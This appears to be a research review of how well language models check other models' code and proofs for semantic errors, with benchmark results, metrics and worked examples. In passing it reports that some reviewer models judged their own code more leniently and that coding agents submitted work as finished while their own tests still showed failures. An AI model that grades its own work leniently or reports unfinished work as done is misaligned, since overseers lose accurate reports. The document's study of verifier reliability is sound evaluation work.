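# Using a language model to check another model's output for semantic errors: how well self-checking and model verifiers work

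## What does it mean for a model to check an output for semantic errors?

Large language models now write code, proofs and reports faster than people can read them, so people often have a model check the work too. The model reads a finished piece of work and judges whether it is right. A company may use that verdict to decide whether to merge code or send it back, and a pipeline may use it to pick one of several candidate answers. The model that wrote the work is the generator, and the model that judges it is the checker, which researchers also call a verifier, critic, reviewer or judge. If the generator and checker are the same model, the check is a self-check, even when the model starts a fresh conversation and has no record of having written the work. A check by a different model is a cross-model check.

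An output has a semantic error when it is well formed and looks plausible but its meaning is wrong. Many other mistakes can be found without a model reading the output, because they cause a visible failure that a semantic error does not. For example, a missing bracket stops the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, and a division by zero halts the program with an error message.

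### An error at the boundary

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that tests whether two time intervals overlap, and specifies that intervals which merely touch count as overlapping. A model returns this:

```python
def overlaps(a_start, a_end, b_start, b_end):
    return a_start < b_end and b_start < a_end
```

The function runs and reads well. It correctly returns True for 9–11 and 10–12, and False for 9–10 and 11–12. But for 9–10 and 10–11 it evaluates 10 < 10 and returns False, where the specification requires True. Both comparisons should have been "less than or equal" (`<=`). The function will pass any test suite that doesn't include touching intervals. In software for booking meeting rooms, where one meeting may begin the minute another ends, the same line would be correct. Someone who sees only the code cannot tell whether it is wrong, because the error is a mismatch between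 the code and the request.

That dependence on intent makes semantic errors awkward to study. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 faulty programs from seven models, limiting the study to those that failed to compile or crashed. Such failures produce a diagnostic message, whereas recognising a wrong result requires reasoning about what the program should do. *Position Paper* (2025), on programming-language techniques for generated code, makes the same point by ranking errors, with syntax errors at the bottom, crashes above them and functional errors near the top. Compilers catch the simple cases at the bottom.

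Silent failures are common. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real defects that one change to an open-source project introduced and a later change repaired. In 129 of them, the program never crashes, and the test that exposes the defect fails on an assertion (a comparison of the actual result with the expected one). In one case, a change to how the testing tool Pytest recognises a virtual environment (a self-contained Python installation) passed review, but it relied on a marker file that the package manager conda does not create. Users were reporting breakage 23 days later.

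Some researchers use "semantic" more loosely. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) counts treating a number as a data structure among "syntax and semantic" issues, although a compiler rejects that at once. Such errors are easy to find by other means, and a model is not necessarily good at finding them. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct judged answers to programming questions and often approved code that did not parse, which a simple syntax check would have caught. Its score fell by less than three points while most of the answers became invalid.

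### What the checker does, and what it has to go on

The simplest task is a verdict, in which the checker accepts or rejects the output. In localisation, the checker also identifies where the error is, which in the interval function is at the comparison signs. In a critique, it explains the error in words, for instance that the function returns False for touching intervals when it should return True. In a choice, it picks between two candidates, such as the versions with `<` and `<=`.

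A checker that succeeds at one of these tasks can fail at the others. It might reject the interval function for the wrong reason, such as that the function ignores time zones, and still get full credit if only its verdict is scored. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) avoids this by giving a reviewing agent credit on each of its 265 flawed code changes only if one of the agent's findings identifies the vulnerability in question. Locating an error is also harder than detecting one. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, gave 29 checkers model-written solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and all 29 scored lower at naming the first faulty step than at judging the whole solution. Part of that drop is expected because the solutions have about nine steps, so a random guess at the step is right less often than a random yes-or-no guess.

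Choosing between candidate answers can be much easier than judging a single one, because the differences between candidates offer clues about which is right. A checker looking at a single program doesn't have those clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without showing it the question. It was right 83% of the time on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

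The information a checker is given matters at least as much as its task. With only the output, it can find internal contradictions and little else, and the interval function contains none. If it also has the request, it can in principle find the error. If it has a reference answer, its job changes from judging correctness to comparing two answers. Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of a reference answer on competition mathematics using Scott's π, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. High scores from studies that supply reference answers are therefore weak evidence that a model can check new work, which has no reference answer.

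What a checker can find also depends on its tools. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave their reviewing models the text of a bug report, the full code repository and a command line for writing and running tests. They withheld the official fix and the tests used for scoring. This is close to what a careful human reviewer has. A checker with this access can run `overlaps(9, 10, 10, 11)` and inspect the result, but it still has to come up with that input.

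### How experimenters know the truth

Scoring a checker requires knowing which outputs are wrong. For code, researchers usually run hidden tests that neither the generator nor the checker sees. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used such tests to sort programs written by ten coding models into correct and incorrect, then paired each incorrect program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. This pairing prevents a checker from scoring well just by recognising which models are weak or which tasks are hard.

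For questions with a single answer, experimenters compare the final answer with the known one, and for puzzles such as Sudoku they apply the rules. These methods don't work for proofs, and even in ordinary mathematics a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Pandit and colleagues instead hired experts to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours of work. They also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

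None of these methods is infallible. Shen and colleagues studied patches (proposed code changes) that pass a benchmark's own tests but fail a stronger set. They rechecked all 90 of their labels by hand and with a model, and 11 changed. Eight "wrong" patches turned out to be acceptable, mostly because the stronger test required some detail of the official fix that the bug report never mentions, such as the name of a helper function, and three "correct" patches turned out to be wrong. Even after the recheck, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepts one of them has not clearly made a mistake. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, a judge model attributed at least one failure to the task itself in 29 of 744 attempts (3.9%). Faulty labels can also make reviewers look worse than they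 are. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models as reviewers of chip designs, most reviewers seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator, but this apparent weakness disappeared after an audit of the simulations behind the labels.

Experimenters can avoid some of this trouble by planting errors in correct work, so that they know where each error is and what the correct version looks like. But planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. *RTLReviewBench* offers the cleanest comparison because it keeps the chip designs the same. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real model-written bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, probably because a planted bug, such as a swapped operator, changes one visible symbol, while a natural one sits in code that a model generated to look right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap in code review. F1 scores, which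 range from 0 to 1, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. However, the planted bugs were also short, familiar and presented one at a time, and the real ones were none of these, so who made the error cannot explain the whole gap.

Planted errors can be subtle. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, had a model write bugs into 12,629 Python programs, and these were harder for other models to repair than the bugs in existing benchmarks. The planted bugs in *BuggyMLE* (2026) are rated for realism on a scale from 1, for open sabotage with an invented comment to excuse it, to 5, for slips that an honest engineer might make. Even planted errors that closely match natural ones may not be an adequate substitute. Those in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*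 (2025) covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made on their own, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. A catch rate on planted errors may therefore not hold for the errors that models make on their own.

### Measuring a checker

A checker that gives verdicts can be described by its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs it rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, since one that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. In practice, the two rates tend to rise together. The wording of the prompt can also have a large effect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning chains, a generic prompt caught 31% of planted omissions and a prompt that listed the types of error caught 79%, both with false alarms on 20% of clean chains. A prompt aimed specifically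 at omissions caught 90% but gave false alarms on half of the clean chains.

Take 100 outputs of which 10 are wrong, and a checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It rejects 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and 18 of the 90 correct ones, so it flags 26 in all, and fewer than a third of its flags are deserved. It accepts 74, of which 2 are wrong. Anyone who uses only the accepted outputs has gone from 90% correct to about 97.3%. Next to it, consider a "checker" that accepts everything unread:

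| | Checker in the example | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 0% |
| Raw accuracy (share of verdicts that are right) | 80% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | 80% | 0% |
| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correct among accepted outputs | 97.3% | 90% |
| Verifier gain | 7.3 points | 0 points |

The useless checker has the higher raw accuracy. This happens whenever most outputs are correct, as they normally are with a good generator, so the other measures are needed.

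Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct outputs accepted, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Youden's J, which comes from diagnostic testing, is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the two measures carry the same information, since balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2. The paper also interprets J as the fraction of a true difference in error rates that a checker reports on average. If two generators' true error rates differ by 10 points, a checker with J = 0.6 will report an average difference of 6 points.

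Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two shares that balanced accuracy averages, so it is low when either share is low. In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% on single proof steps, which looks slightly better than guessing, but a balanced F1 of 18.4%. Together, these figures imply that the model accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught about 10% of the faulty ones.

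Verifier gain, a measure from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, is the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of all outputs that are correct. With *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{(1-e)(1-f) + e(1-c)} - (1-e).$$

If some outputs are right and some are wrong, the gain is positive exactly when *c* exceeds *f*, which means J is above zero. The size of the gain depends heavily on how often the generator is wrong. The checker from the example adds 7.3 points when a tenth of the outputs are wrong and 30 points when half of them are. Lu and colleagues derived the measure for a system that keeps generating until the checker accepts an output, and in their trials it predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

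Papers differ in what they call a "positive". Lu and colleagues, Pandit and colleagues, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) count correct outputs as positives, so a false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepted, and the true negative rate is the catch rate. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a false positive is a clean chain that the checker flagged. Shen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling an accepted wrong patch a "false success" and a rejected correct one a "false alarm". The choice of convention changes ordinary F1, which combines precision and recall for the positive class. The checker in the example scores 0.44 if errors are the positives and 0.88 if correct outputs are. Balanced accuracy, balanced F1 and J are the same under both conventions.

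### Why checking might be easier than producing

The case for using a model as a checker is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Zhou and colleagues call this verification asymmetry and give the example of factorising a large number, which is hard even though multiplying the two primes to confirm the result is trivial. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. A model solving a problem must find a whole chain of consistent deductions, but to check a solution it only has to judge whether each deduction holds. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves, for one class of trained judges, that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its own chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. Its test case is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through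 a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route takes a single pass along it, even though finding one can take a very long search.

The advantage depends on the output containing the evidence needed to check it. A proposed route contains that evidence, but a bare claim that no such route exists doesn't, nor does the total of a long column of figures. Checking the total usually means adding the column again, and a checker that adds no better than the generator will make mistakes about as often. Completeness is also hard to check. Yin (2026) illustrates this with equations in *Grading the Graders*, where substituting a proposed root confirms that it is a root but doesn't show whether the solver missed another. Similarly, one input that the interval function handles wrongly is enough to reject it, but accepting it requires confidence about every input,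 including the one where the intervals touch. For plain facts, the checker may have nothing to work through, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models recognise facts more reliably than they produce them only when their exposure to those facts in training falls within a certain range.

Pandit and colleagues tested the asymmetry by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge its own olympiad solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but it is a low standard. A checker that calls every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so it matches the generator's score without catching any errors. To score higher than the generator, a checker only has to reject more faulty steps than sound ones.

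## How well do models find errors in mathematical reasoning?

Checkers are easiest to study closely in mathematics, because a solution divides into steps and an expert can mark each one right or wrong. The most detailed results come from Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025. The best checker in that study judged most steps correctly, but many of the others accepted nearly everything as correct.

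### Olympiad solutions, step by step

Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or the ability to run code. The team discarded solutions with degenerate text or a few very long steps, which left 200. More than three-quarters of these are for open-ended questions, so a checker can't judge them just by remembering the final answer.

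The expert graders had the official solutions and applied strict competition standards, so a true step counted as wrong if it used a result without adequate support. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct. All three models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps.

Each of the 29 checkers labelled every step. Pandit and colleagues used those labels to judge the whole solution, rejecting it if the checker had faulted any step. In a separate test, the checker had to identify the first faulty step or say that there was none. The table gives the balanced accuracy of seven checkers on the three tasks.

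| Checker | Single steps | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| o3 | 78.7% | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 66.8% | 41.8% |

Whole-solution scores somewhat overstate how well the checkers find errors, because a checker that objects to a correct step in a wrong solution still gets credit for rejecting the solution. When the checkers must instead identify the first error, GPT-5's score drops to 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 52%, although part of Gemini's drop comes from the wording of the prompt.

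Weak checkers mostly fail by accepting faulty steps. Claude Sonnet 4's balanced accuracy of 70.6% and balanced F1 of 60.4% imply that it accepted about 97% of the sound steps and caught only about 44% of the faulty ones. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 98% and 14%, and the catch rate approaches zero further down the ranking. Approval from such a checker is very weak evidence that a step is right. A step picked at random from the benchmark has a 58% chance of being right, compared with 61% for a step that GPT-4.1 has approved.

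A typical missed error is a claim that sounds right but lacks support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held in general. Human graders objected that an equality at one point doesn't make two polynomials identical. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, did not flag the step.

Checkers scored higher on older tests. ProcessBench, from 2024, also tests whether a checker can find the first error in a solution, but its solutions come from weaker generators, and about nine in ten of them are for questions with a single final answer. The best checker on ProcessBench was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (a model trained to score individual reasoning steps), with a balanced F1 of 78.3. It scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The problems, generators and grading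 standard all differ between the two benchmarks, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, a good ProcessBench score is poor evidence that a checker can handle a current model's work.

The 29 checkers all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced most of them, but the top score has hardly changed. In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning Jury*) reran the step-labelling task with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own longer prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus missed more than a third of the faulty steps. The Opus and Gemini scores can't be compared fairly with the 2025 scores, because the new prompt seems to lower some models' scores by several points: gpt-oss-120B went from 74.6 with the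 old prompt to at most 69.3 with the new one. The top score may have stalled at about 85 partly because of the labels, since experts can disagree about how much support a step needs.

### What makes an error hard to catch

Hard2Verify uses only olympiad problems and three generators, so it can't separate the effect of a hard problem from that of a strong generator. Zhou and colleagues varied both, along with the checker. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and checkers. The mathematical part of the study has 2,347 problems with known answers, from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. The checkers then judged a sample of these attempts, half right and half wrong where possible.

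Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Checkers accepted more of the correct solutions as problems got easier, while their catch rate showed no clear trend. Their written reasoning suggests this is because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem their own answer is often wrong, so they reject a correct solution that disagrees with it. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false alarms contained a solving mistake of this kind.

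Models catch a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator is stronger. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. Weak models contradict themselves or make errors that show on the surface. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the later steps look sound. A separate judge model found that surface errors became rarer as generators improved, which supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, which might make the example extreme, but nearly all the checkers showed the trend. Pandit and colleagues also saw it among newer models, where all three models that had written solutions were best at catching Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes.

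Published catch rates measured on older models' mistakes will probably be too high for a newer generator. This also helps to explain why verifiers score lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench.

The checker's own ability to solve problems matters as well, though how much depends on the problem. Averaged over everything, balanced accuracy rises almost in a straight line with the share of problems a checker can solve. Zhou and colleagues then split the problems by difficulty:

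- On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, the straight line holds, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard ones, solved 10–30% of the time, accuracy levels off at about 65% and better solvers gain little.
- On easy ones, solved 80–90% of the time, accuracy climbs steadily and then shoots up among checkers that solve more than about 90% of such problems themselves.

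Much of this happens because checkers tend to re-solve the problem themselves. On medium problems, only some checkers can find the right answer, which gives them something reliable to compare with. On hard problems, even the best of the 15 usually had no reliable answer to compare with. The jump on easy problems is harder to explain. Perhaps the mistakes models make there come from traps that only the most dependable solvers avoid.

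All 15 models are now well out of date, so figures such as the 17% catch rate may not apply to newer ones. The general trends seem more likely to hold. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with the much larger Qwen3-235B. Problem difficulty still affected how often verifiers accepted correct solutions, and errors from strong generators were still harder to catch, but long reasoning changed how the catch rate varied with difficulty.

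A more basic limit is that Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, which is a loose standard for reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) judged 200 model-written solutions to competition problems both by matching the final answer and by having GPT-5.4 assess the full argument. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Proofs usually have no final answer to match, so the checker has to follow the argument itself.

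### Does a checker need to be able to solve the problem?

Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker might be able to follow an argument it could not have found. The three models that wrote the solutions judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps.

But a checker that approved every step would match the generators' score, so the comparison doesn't show that a weaker model can check a stronger one. The 29 checkers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that weaker models are worse at checking.

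A fairer test has models both prove and judge proofs of the same problems. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven models wrote proofs and also judged 91 existing ones. A rejection counted only if the model's explanation matched what experts had found wrong. Better provers had higher catch rates (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to accept a smaller share of the sound proofs (correlation −0.49). These effects largely cancelled, leaving a correlation of 0.21 between proving ability and balanced F1, which is hard to tell from zero with only 11 models.

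GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was the best prover, with 62% of its proofs correct. It also had the highest catch rate, finding 64% of the flawed proofs, but it accepted only 53% of the sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 37% of its proofs correct, caught 41% of the flawed proofs and accepted 99% of the sound ones. Proving ability does seem to help a model find errors, but it doesn't determine how serious an error must be for the model to reject a proof.

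Small checkers also let errors through for reasons other than missing ability. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied proofs that the open model gpt-oss-120B had wrongly approved. Sometimes it repeated the flawed argument and endorsed it. In other cases it identified a gap, supplied the missing justification itself and then passed the proof as if the justification had been there all along. The team searched for prompts that would prevent these failures, such as one telling the checker to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors at least once, although the strictest single prompt found only 108. The model could mostly handle the mathematics, but getting a usable verdict from it is harder because several of the prompts also made it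 reject many correct proofs, up to 37% for one of them.

### Grading whole proofs in 2026

Two of the 2026 studies give quite different impressions of how good current checkers are. In one, Naik and colleagues tested six models on olympiad proofs that humans had graded from 0 to 7, counting anything below 7 as wrong. Averaged over three prompts, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models gave about as many false alarms as the large ones, but their miss rate on flawed proofs was about 13 percentage points higher.

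Kong and colleagues report much lower scores on their full set of 888 proofs, which covers undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. The table counts detected errors in two ways, first by the verdict alone and then by also requiring an explanation consistent with the experts' findings.

| Checker | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Catch rate, right reason needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
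| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best checkers approved more than a quarter of the flawed proofs. The catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points on average when checkers also had to give the correct reason for rejecting a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems in the same study, but as a checker it approved more than 60% of the flawed proofs.

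Some of this is due to how the proofs were chosen. Kong and colleagues kept proofs that a smaller model judged inconsistently over several attempts, and discarded those that were trivial to judge. Their proofs are therefore harder than an ordinary sample, and the catch rates are best read as performance on plausible, error-prone work. The models also already have successors. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro had very different results in the two studies, so a single figure for how well a model checks proofs can be misleading.

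The choice of prompt can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts, one of which told models to assess proofs strictly, step by step. With that prompt, most models missed almost no errors, but only because they began rejecting correct proofs as well, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

Much of the disagreement between checkers and experts concerns omitted steps. Petrov and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B as a cheap filter that compares the final answer with the known one and then checks whether the solution is complete. It disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 17 of their 200 solutions. The team inspected these by hand and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 13. In 10 of those, the filter had accepted a solution with an important step missing, usually one whose method could have worked if the argument had been finished. In two more, it had rejected a sound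 solution for handling similar cases by analogy, and the last involved a garbled problem statement. The filter's accuracy, with the known answer available, was therefore 93.5%, assuming the two models were right whenever they agreed. They could have made the same mistakes, so the true accuracy may be lower.

GPT-5.5 makes the opposite mistake. In an analysis by Kong and colleagues, it rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about conventional omissions, equivalent wordings or choices of notation. How much a proof can leave out depends on its reader, so a checker that hasn't been told who the proof is for has to guess. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of model judges on university-level proofs, therefore includes a rubric for expert readers, which allows a proof to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial.

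Giving a proof partial credit is harder than judging it right or wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions worth anywhere from 0 to 7 points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a large difference in marks lowers the score far more than a small one. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 when it graded in the ordinary way, even with the official solution and marking scheme, and without those aids the best reached 0.53. Several models graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave about 1.4 points too many on average. These numbers are rough because there were only 48 solutions and the errors were planted.

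### Research mathematics

There is less evidence from research mathematics. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked 21 complete proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and averaged 16 correct verdicts per trial over three trials. It caught about 77% of the invalid proofs and wrongly flagged about 24% of the valid ones. Some false alarms arise because mathematicians in a field rely on unwritten conventions, which a model may take for mistakes.

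*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers 26 published mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, and finds that a single call to a current model would have caught more than half of the errors. This result has practical value because the papers' own authors had missed the errors. Since every paper in the test is flawed, the test can't show how often the model would report errors in a correct paper.

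A model judge's approval is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when most of the proofs it checks are wrong. *LemmaBench* (2026) tested models on proving lemmas (supporting results) from research mathematics, and they succeeded on only 7–12% of them. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and confirmed 67–83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs. Even a quite good judge can produce this result. Suppose 10 of 100 proofs are right, and a judge accepts 9 of them and catches 95% of the 90 wrong ones. It still accepts four or five wrong proofs, so only about two-thirds of the proofs it accepts are correct. That 95% catch rate is higher than any achieved with a tolerable false-alarm rate in the studies of whole proofs above.

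### Models trained to check proofs

Training a model specifically to find errors can help a good deal. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model that approved most of what it read, and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert annotations. Rewarding it for the right explanation as well as the right verdict raised its catch rate from 67% to 72%. Adding more flawed proofs to the training data raised the catch rate to 80%, but the model then accepted only 57% of sound proofs. The team corrected the imbalance by having models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and using the repaired versions as examples of sound proofs.

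On 94 proofs kept out of training, the resulting checker had a balanced F1 of 79.1, up from 61.5 before training. It reached 82.1 when a proof passed only if the checker approved it in all eight separate readings. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. The result is impressive for a model of this size, but the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, so it is less certain that the gain carries over to new problems.

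Petrov and colleagues tested OPC-R1-8B, an earlier small model trained to judge proofs, on 200 solutions. It judged 71.5% of them correctly, which is below the accuracy its developers had reported. Petrov and colleagues attribute the gap to harder problems and to stronger generators, whose errors are more difficult to spot. Any checker trained on examples from older models could lose accuracy in the same way.

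Expert labels are also expensive, so researchers have looked for other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a program that mechanically verifies formal proofs, to label every step in 10,634 ordinary-language proofs. The checker trained on these labels reads ordinary language and doesn't need Lean. With the same training method and budget, checkers trained on these labels beat checkers trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, on four of five benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from better labels or simply from training on proofs. The faulty steps all came from one model family, Claude, so the range of errors may be narrow.

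Planted errors are the cheapest source of training data, but so far they look the least promising for checking new work. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write deliberately flawed proofs and trained two Qwen3.5 models on them. Training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's agreement with the correct grades from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a reference solution and marking scheme. Without those, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance.

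## Can a model tell correct code from wrong code by reviewing it?

In a November 2026 test, ten coding models reviewed a set of programs, half of which were wrong, and judged them correctly only 53% of the time. The models were free to run the code, which ought to make it easier to check than a mathematical proof in ordinary language.

Older models were poor at this too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models could judge whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, judged half of the wrong functions to be correct. GPT-4-turbo is long obsolete, whereas the November 2026 test used some of the strongest models available at the time.

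### Ten models review one another's work

The newer result comes from BOBA-Bench, in which coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) work through series of requests to change real Python projects. For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 pairs of implementations from each of ten models. Each pair had one wrong and one correct implementation of the same request. An implementation counted as wrong if it failed the hidden tests for its request or broke a test that had passed before. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, including its own.

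Each review started in a fresh container with a generous budget of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool use. The reviewer could write and run tests but was not told who had written the code. At the end, it accepted the implementation, rejected it or abstained.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
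| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |

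A pair counts as judged correctly if the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. Reviews without a verdict count as neither acceptances nor rejections, so J for the two GLM models is lower than you would expect from the first two columns.

Seven of the models approved almost everything. The three from OpenAI rejected about half of what they read, although they were much more lenient with their own code. Their strictness did not make them better at telling correct code from wrong code. GPT-6 Astra's figures imply that it gave the correct and wrong versions opposite verdicts in only about 16% of pairs, and in nearly half of those it approved the wrong version and rejected the correct one. Random verdicts with the same rejection rates would have differed in about half of the pairs. So Astra's verdict seems to depend mainly on the request or the project, and much less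 on which implementation it is reading.

Claude Opus 5.5 did better than chance, judging 19% of pairs correctly and only about 4% backwards, but the practical benefit is small. If 10% of implementations are wrong, keeping only those Opus 5.5 approves raises the share of correct ones from 90% to about 91.5%.

### Were the easy errors already gone?

The wrong implementations may be an unfair sample of bugs, because a capable agent had worked on each one and submitted it as finished, usually after testing it. That work should have removed the crashes and obvious slips, so a reviewer would presumably catch more in rougher code.

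The agents' own testing was a weaker filter than one might expect. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions. When those tests passed, the submission still failed the hidden tests for its request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Testing during the work probably removes many mistakes that this comparison can't capture. But some of the remaining errors had already shown up in the agents' own test output. In at least 43 of 300 sampled missed errors from earlier runs of five models, that output named a test that the hidden grader later marked as failed, and the last mention of the test still reported a failure.

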